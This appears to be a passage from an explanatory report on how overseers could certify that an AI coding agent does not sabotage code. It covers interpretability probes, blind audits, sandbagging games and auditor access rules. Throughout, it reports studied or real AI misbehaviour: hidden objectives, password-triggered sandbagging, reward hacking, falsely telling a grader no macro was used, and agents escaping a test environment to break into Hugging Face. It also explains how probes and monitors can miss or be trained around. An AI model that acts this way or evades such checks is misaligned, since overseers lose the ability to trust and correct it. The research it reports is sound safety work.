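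To find out whether a state affects the output, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly. In steering, they add a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activations:

$$h \to h + \alpha v.$$

The direction can be a feature, or the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one with an honest answer and one with a dishonest answer. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

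Some newer tools describe activations in words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. For training, it needs examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement. One copy of the model turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and a second copy, $AR$, turns the text back into an activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average error

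$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z) \rVert^2.$$

A description therefore counts as good if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variance.

This training does not reward true statements, and the descriptions often contain false details. One description, produced for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring positions in the text. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking them with other methods.

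Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, uses averaged gradients to read out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

### Correlation, cause and completeness

These methods support claims of different strength:

| Claim about the coding agent | Typical evidence | What could still be wrong |
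|---|---|---|
| Correlation: a certain signal is usually present when the agent inserts a flaw | Probes, features, descriptions in words | The signal may accompany the flaw without causing it |
| Causal role: removing the signal stops those flaws | Patching, steering | Other signals may cause other flaws |
| Completeness: no other internal state leads to a deliberate flaw | An account of everything that affects the output | Nothing, but nobody has such an account of a large model |

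One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why correlation can mislead. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, which looks like evidence that the model was being deceptive.

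However, these references appeared only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature had contributed to the answer. The model had worked out the result while reading the question, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's. An overseer could investigate in the same way whether the coding agent inserted a particular flaw deliberately.

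In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to name a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation, then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activation at that single position, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward influenced its choice.

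Steering can also fail when the interpretation is right. An edit meant to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time, possibly because the model had spread its plan over several positions in the text. If an overseer removes one suspicious signal and the behaviour continues, the signal may still be one of its causes.

Completeness is much further off. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million features would be at most 3% of them. A better reconstruction score would not show completeness either. Missing a signal that appears in one activation in a million adds only about a millionth to a tool's average error, so training does little to make the tool detect it. A rare trigger for sabotage could produce such a signal. Compact proofs allow for everything an explanation leaves out, but so far only for very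 small models.

### Deception probes and the base rate

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported some of the best results for probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probes scored 0.96–0.999 on AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive response receives a higher score than a random honest one. When the threshold was set so that 1% of honest responses raised an alarm, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites these figures.

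Suppose a company runs such a probe on a million responses, of which one in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of them:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms are correct, but the probe is still useful for monitoring. A reviewer who checks the roughly 10,000 flagged responses instead of all one million will see 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. An unflagged response is about 20 times less likely to be deceptive than an average response.

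The overseer of the coding agent has a harder job, because the certificate allows only one deliberate flaw in a million tasks. If the overseer believes the false-alarm rate is 1% but it is really 1.1%, a million tasks will produce about 1,000 more alarms than expected. The overseer could not distinguish these from 1,000 deliberate flaws by the count alone. Somebody would have to investigate every alarm, and reading the code often does not show whether a flaw was deliberate.

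The 95–99% figure also comes from deception that researchers staged. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used a similar training method. They told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with true or false statements, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. Such a probe might detect that a model is playing a role or stating a falsehood, but a coding agent can insert a flaw without doing either.

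To measure how many real cases of deception a probe catches, researchers would need a collection of such cases. If they found the cases by other means, the collection would lack the deceptions that were hardest to find. A probe can also stop working if developers train a model to avoid triggering it. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training can hide a behaviour from such detectors.

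Probes are easier to validate when researchers can confirm the misbehaviour independently. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its task or grader to get a high score. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. Researchers can often confirm reward hacking by checking whether the model did the task, but no similar check exists for a deliberate security flaw.

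### Hidden objectives and training data

In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an influential one. The researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden aim of exploiting errors in reward models, the automated graders that score a model's outputs during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal why.

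Three of the four teams discovered the hidden aim. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither. Some of the successful teams used interpretability tools effectively, but the result does not show whether access to the weights or to the data mattered more.

Later experiments in which AI agents did the auditing suggest that the data mattered a great deal. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated tool for finding incriminating documents. In their own experiments, agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, often found them almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in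 the later stages.

Such a search helps only if the data contain an obvious cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested auditors without access to the training data. Auditors given descriptions of the model's activations uncovered the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, while those using other tools did so in less than 3%. This success came from the model's internals, although the network that wrote the descriptions had started as a copy of the altered model and so had also absorbed the invented documents. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular habits of the model but not the motive behind them.

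These figures indicate how much an overseer should conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the audit would find one 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit without a finding, the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.85}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.85} \approx 8.6\%.$$

If an audit that detects 90% of hidden objectives found none, the probability that the agent has one would fall from 10% to 1.1%. This would improve on testing in cases where the trigger never appears in the tests, because even three million clean tasks would leave the probability at 10%.

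### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each version, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of every run.

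| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, without a chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Writing the beginning of the model's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, and each relied on another language model to generate many varied prompts. Without those prompts, the techniques did no better than ordinary conversation, because the auditor used them rarely or badly.

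Tools that read or changed activations helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty made the audits worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the auditor to follow false leads.

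Some failures came from the auditor rather than the tools. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made the connection.

On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Even these results may overstate how well an overseer could certify a system, because the auditor knew that every model had exactly one planted behaviour, whereas a real overseer must also be able to recognise a model that has none.

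### The sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues ran an audit at UK AISI to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. They included some models that were not sandbagging. An overseer who misses sandbagging might wrongly certify a model as safe because it seems too weak to cause harm.

A red team prepared five models. One, Cedar, imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless its input contained a password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, unless the description of its tools had unusual indentation. The other three were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

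| Model | Truth | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The team's confidence percentages are probably exaggerated, because winning required at least 90% confidence that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% for each benign one.

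The team had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Its deception probes had correctly pointed to Cedar, with raised scores on many tasks, but the team did not trust them enough. Some doubt was reasonable, because double negatives also set off the probes. Maple scored high only because the team had compared it with a small, unrepresentative set of ordinary conversations. On Oak, the probe's score did not rise even when the team told the model to underperform, so the team rightly ignored the probe's result there.

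In the second phase, the team exposed Cedar by fine-tuning it on a single correct answer, after which its scores rose sharply across tasks. One example cannot teach a model much, so the large jump suggests that Cedar already had the ability. The team ran out of time to try the same method on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points.

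However, the benign model, Baobab, also gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider this kind of training more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The overseer must be able to train the model but does not need to interpret its activations.

### Amodei and Nanda

Amodei and Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, disagree about how far this research can go. Amodei hopes for a kind of brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including deception and power-seeking. Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current approaches are unlikely to make either interpretability or black-box methods highly reliable for superhuman systems. He still favours interpretability research as one of several layers of protection.

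Amodei's case for interpretability begins with the premise that behaviour is poor evidence about deception. He compares questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Nanda accepts that a capable deceiver could pass behavioural tests, but denies that this makes interpretability reliable. In *AuditBench*, questioning worked better than reading activations. This doesn't refute Amodei's premise, because those models had only a trained habit of not confessing, and a model that planned its deception could be harder to expose by questioning.

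A second premise is that researchers can learn to read a model's internals well enough to catch problems that don't show in its behaviour. Amodei points to the millions of features found so far, and to circuits, which are groups of features that carry out steps of reasoning. Nanda objects that the methods leave errors and unexplained parts, and that failing to find deception does not show that there is none. This objection is hard to answer when certifying that deception is absent, because no current method is close to complete. It is weaker against Amodei's actual goal, since a scan could find most problems without finding all of them.

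Amodei and Nanda also disagree about timing. Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, possibly before the scan. A year before the 2027 target, the best published success rate on the hidden-objective model without its training data is 12–15%. On this evidence, Nanda's doubts look better founded for the near term, though better auditors could still raise the figure quickly.

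Seth and Sankarapu take a position between the two, arguing that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives, and that interpretability is necessary to show this but not yet sufficient. They want evaluators to add probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training to their existing tests. This would improve the evidence, but any claim that a model has no hidden objectives would still depend on what the added methods can miss.

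Both Nanda's and Amodei's organisations have since moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and others at Google DeepMind describe their team's change from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals for this, it misbehaved more often in some cases. The researchers could learn this without understanding the rest of the model.

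*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now favours work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have become harder to monitor by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents, where it matters what a model represented about its situation when it acted.

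### Internal evidence in release decisions

Anthropic has used internal evidence in its pre-release audits, mostly to explain particular behaviours. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker. Researchers then searched the training data for a cause and confirmed this hypothesis when they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language.

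During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a training task that required the model to write a program without macros. The model used a macro and added a line to the program saying it had not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a grader, but descriptions of its activations referred to a grader and to the line as a way to mislead it. Although a reader of the program could have seen the false statement, the descriptions also suggested why the model wrote it.

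Anthropic also uses a model's internals to judge how far to trust its other tests. It reports signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested in 16% of runs of a destructive-coding evaluation, although the model never wrote that it did. The figure was 26% on a common coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. An overseer who sees these figures should put less weight on good behaviour in the two tests.

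Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using their measure of test awareness to compare tests, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in one. The measure rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it the other way. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. But the percentage depends on how many positions they sampled, because they counted a run as showing awareness if any of 50 randomly chosen positions did. In one blackmail test, the measure also missed cases in which the model had openly written that it suspected a test.

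The computation required also limits how much an overseer can examine. Describing a single activation takes hundreds of fragments of generated text, so describing every position in a long transcript is impractical. For the coding agent, an overseer could run a lightweight probe on every task and generate descriptions only for tasks the probe flags. But if the probe missed a deliberate flaw, the overseer would not generate descriptions for that task.

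## How deeply outside auditors can examine a model and its developer

An outside auditor can run a probe on a coding agent only if the developer provides the agent's activations. The developer also controls access to the training data, internal logs and staff. An outside auditor's certificate therefore depends partly on what the developer chose to share and on whether that information was accurate and complete.

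### What queries cannot reveal

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access partly because auditors can try only a tiny share of all inputs and developers can train a model to pass known tests. They add that such access doesn't let auditors examine the parts of a system separately. For example, if a filter blocks a coding agent's insecure code before the auditor sees it, the auditor cannot tell how often the agent writes such code or what would happen if the filter failed.

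With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, attack its activations directly, and fine-tune it to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. They may also find evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. Casper and colleagues argue that balanced answers would be weaker evidence that it doesn't than finding that no classifier can use the model's activations to distinguish the two groups. However, a poor classifier can fail even when the activations do contain that information.

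Later auditing games gave a mixed picture of white-box access. Fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model that questioning had missed, but tools that read activations often helped less than better prompts did. The case for outside-the-box access is easier to make, because some facts about a system's origin and surroundings are not in the model at all:

- Training data can contain the cause of a fault. Casper and colleagues cite auditors who found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets.
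- Training code and settings save time. Working out how to fine-tune a large model properly can take weeks or months, and an auditor can reuse what the developer has already learned.
- Versions saved during training can show a tendency that the finished model hides. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning. They warn that signs of scheming can likewise increase during training and then disappear from view if the model learns to word its reasoning innocuously.
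- Internal logs show what the system did at work and how staff dealt with earlier incidents.
- Interviews show how people apply written policies in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether they expect current alignment techniques to remain reliable for the next three, six and twelve months.

### How trust in the developer enters the certificate

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the coding agent's training data included examples of sabotage, and the developer then supplies records that show none. The overseer's new estimate should depend on how often a developer with such data would still produce clean records, whether through concealment or poor record-keeping. The probability falls only to about 5% if this would happen half the time, but to about 0.6% if it would happen one time in 20. More records from the same source add little if the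 same mistake or the same person shaped them all.

Who picks the sample also matters. If 1% of the training files are faulty, an auditor who draws 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the faulty files. This calculation does not apply if the developer picks the files. Even a random draw covers only the files on the developer's list, so an auditor who has not checked the list must state in the certificate that it is assumed to be complete.

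Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort audits by how much the auditor still has to take on trust. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they could still miss | Readiness (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, the company's written statements, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting, any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
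| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, internal messages about safety, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
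| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments soon. Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

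The sample conclusions are modest. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might confirm that the company's own test results are reproducible and that staff followed the release procedure.

The higher levels mainly reduce doubt about the developer. An AAL-4 audit could establish that the coding agent's developer had hidden nothing important, but the agent could still have a tendency to sabotage that neither the developer nor the auditors know about. Full access to the weights helps auditors find such a tendency only as far as interpretability methods allow. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3.

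### What laws and promises require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, and to give them "appropriate" access. Appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative processes", and the code does not spell out what any of these involves. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a level of access for each:

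| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative processes | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

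Time also limits what evaluators can find. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues consider last more than 20 working days.

The authors matched the levels to the code using their own interpretation, which they expect to change. One problem with this interpretation is that if "best practice" means whatever careful companies currently do, and those companies mostly allow only queries, a signatory can meet the standard by allowing only queries.

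These access levels apply to testing one model for dangerous capabilities, while the assurance levels cover a whole company. Their labels also differ slightly. Brundage and colleagues include the model's scores for possible next words in the "black-box" access of AAL-1, whereas Charnock and colleagues count these scores as grey-box. A certificate should therefore list what the auditors could see, whichever label it uses.

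California's SB 53 relies on disclosure by the developer. Developers of frontier models must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and they must report critical incidents within 15 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. The law does not require an outside audit before release.

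Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules. One rule requires them to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A company could pass the audit by following its published procedures, even if those procedures are too weak to show that its models are safe.

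Under a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so they will choose auditors before they know the standards they have to meet.

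### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now ask for evidence of properties that nobody outside the companies can verify. They call the mismatch the audit gap. For each law or guideline, they compare two levels of access:

- $A$ is the level that the accepted evidence implicitly assumes.
- $V$ is the level that independent evaluators can routinely get.

The scale of auditor access runs from black-box through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box access to "state-embedded" access, in which officials use legal powers to inspect a system. An entry is green if auditors have at least the access they need. If they have less, it is amber when a secure access arrangement could close the gap, and red when the necessary access is not widely used. Seth and Sankarapu mark three of the 21 entries red and most of the others amber. Only Singapore's testing framework is partly green.

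Their colours do not follow from this definition. Their own table lists eight amber entries, including the EU code, as assuming only black-box access. Evaluators routinely get that much, so these entries should be green. SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act both assume black-box access plus documents, but SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Seth and Sankarapu explain the red mark by saying that such evidence cannot verify claims about catastrophic risk, so they are judging what it would take to prove the claim rather than what access the accepted evidence assumes.

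The inventory has other weaknesses. The text counts four red entries where the table has three, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts. They also read a lot into SB 53. The law asks developers to report how they assess catastrophic risk, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that a meaningful report would have to show that a model has no hidden objectives.

The coloured table is therefore poor evidence of how large the gap is or where it is widest. The underlying argument still holds if we define the gap as the difference between the evidence a claim needs and the evidence auditors can get. For claims about hidden objectives, even access to all the weights would not close this gap, because interpretability is still too incomplete.

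Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which an outside verifier reruns a developer's probes and other internal tests inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the model's weights confidential. The verifier would set minimum scores in advance and publish the results even if they fell short. They think parts of this are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but Kimi K3 is 40 times as large as the largest of these. The trial would accept only claims that the verifier can check on a set of test cases, such as that a model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It would not cover a general claim that a model has no hidden objectives, for which the gap matters most.

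### Auditors inside the companies

Seth and Sankarapu based $V$ on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025. Some developers have since begun letting evaluators into their offices. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work with the developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on site.

The first took place in March 2026, when one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks testing part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reports on three weeks of testing by two researchers from METR and Redwood Research. The March and October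 assessments both found gaps in how the companies monitored their internal agents.

The incident investigation shows how access and staffing limit what evaluators can conclude. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days on site. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 to run. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, wrote to OpenAI that the company had dictated the terms and released data from only one week of the operation. If so, the evaluators could not tell how typical that week was. The office added that later findings suggested a broader operation than OpenAI had acknowledged.

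METR also tried to cover several developers at once in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, but the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose.

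In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written mostly at the research centre GovAI, Charnock and colleagues propose a more permanent arrangement. Evaluators would at least examine how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models stay aligned throughout training and use. OpenAI's later pilot with Transluce, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, falls well short of this:

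| | GovAI proposal | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Continuous | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | The same as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
| Further requests | Granted unless there is a specific reason against | OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports what it asked for and received |
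| Publication | Detailed reports at least every quarter | A final report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow right to remove sensitive information | OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unresolved concerns | Senior employee, then the board, and in serious cases a government body | OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

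Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### OpenAI's programme and the dispute with Apollo Research

In September 2026, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company named its first four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

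Critics soon said that OpenAI's programme fell short of its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes. Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

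The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for choosing credible partners when nobody had forced it to. But he also noted, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

Apollo Research had the most ambitious brief. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff would work at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. They would examine four questions:

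- Does training reward subversion?
- Can evaluations bring it out?
- Does it happen when OpenAI uses models internally?
- Would the reasoning behind it be detectable?

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the audit's full scope as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale said the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

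The November announcements do not settle who is right. Apollo's announcement described work on models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", which is hard to reconcile with one part of one model's training. But it also mentioned "scoped rules of access", which could mean something narrower. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could still learn something about whether that part of training rewards subversion, but it could say very little about internal use and nothing about other models.

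OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is important for a certificate because, if Apollo reports that it found no subversion, readers need to know whether it examined a whole development process or only part of it.

### Objections to inside access

Auditors who depend on a developer for access or money may become too lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They would also have someone other than the audited company pay for audits at AAL-3, and they want a body to audit the auditors. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, because OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and the two have not settled the terms of next year's assessment.

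Charnock and colleagues note that when participation is voluntary, developers who take part face legal and reputational risks that those who refuse avoid. They suggest that letting developers withdraw before publication could reassure them. This would distort the public record. If four of ten assessments found serious problems and the developers withdrew from three of those four, the public would see serious problems in only one of seven assessments.

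Developers also want a say in what auditors publish. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, which is reasonable if a flaw could help attackers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

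Charnock and colleagues reply that nuclear and pharmaceutical audits also involve redactions. They would let evaluators keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. That would protect readers from a misleading summary, although readers still couldn't check the missing evidence. It would not make up for a ban on whole subjects. Transluce, for example, is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, even though internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

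Developers also worry about leaks by auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities, and that financial auditors routinely handle confidential data. Employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

A shortage of skilled auditors is harder to overcome. Evaluation organisations may have to move people from research and pre-release testing to embedded assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation and teams drawn from several organisations, and Charnock and colleagues expect demand to attract more evaluators over time. None of this will help much by the accord's deadline at the end of December. Until more auditors are available, a narrow assessment that evaluators can complete properly may be more useful than a broad one they have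 to delegate to unreliable AI agents.

Finally, auditors may get documents when they need to talk to employees. Von Arx argues that employees help auditors find their own blind spots, because outsiders often do not know which documents to ask for. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. But if an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a concern about management may prefer to say nothing.

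## Claims that need less knowledge

An overseer who knows too little to certify that a coding agent almost never inserts a deliberate security flaw may still be able to certify a more limited claim. They could rely on the agent's good track record without understanding what produced it, or argue that the agent is incapable of a certain harm, whatever its aims. They could also approve the agent only for certain work and for a limited time.

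### Relying on what nobody can explain

In medicine, where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than a plausible explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with a convincing explanation did harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

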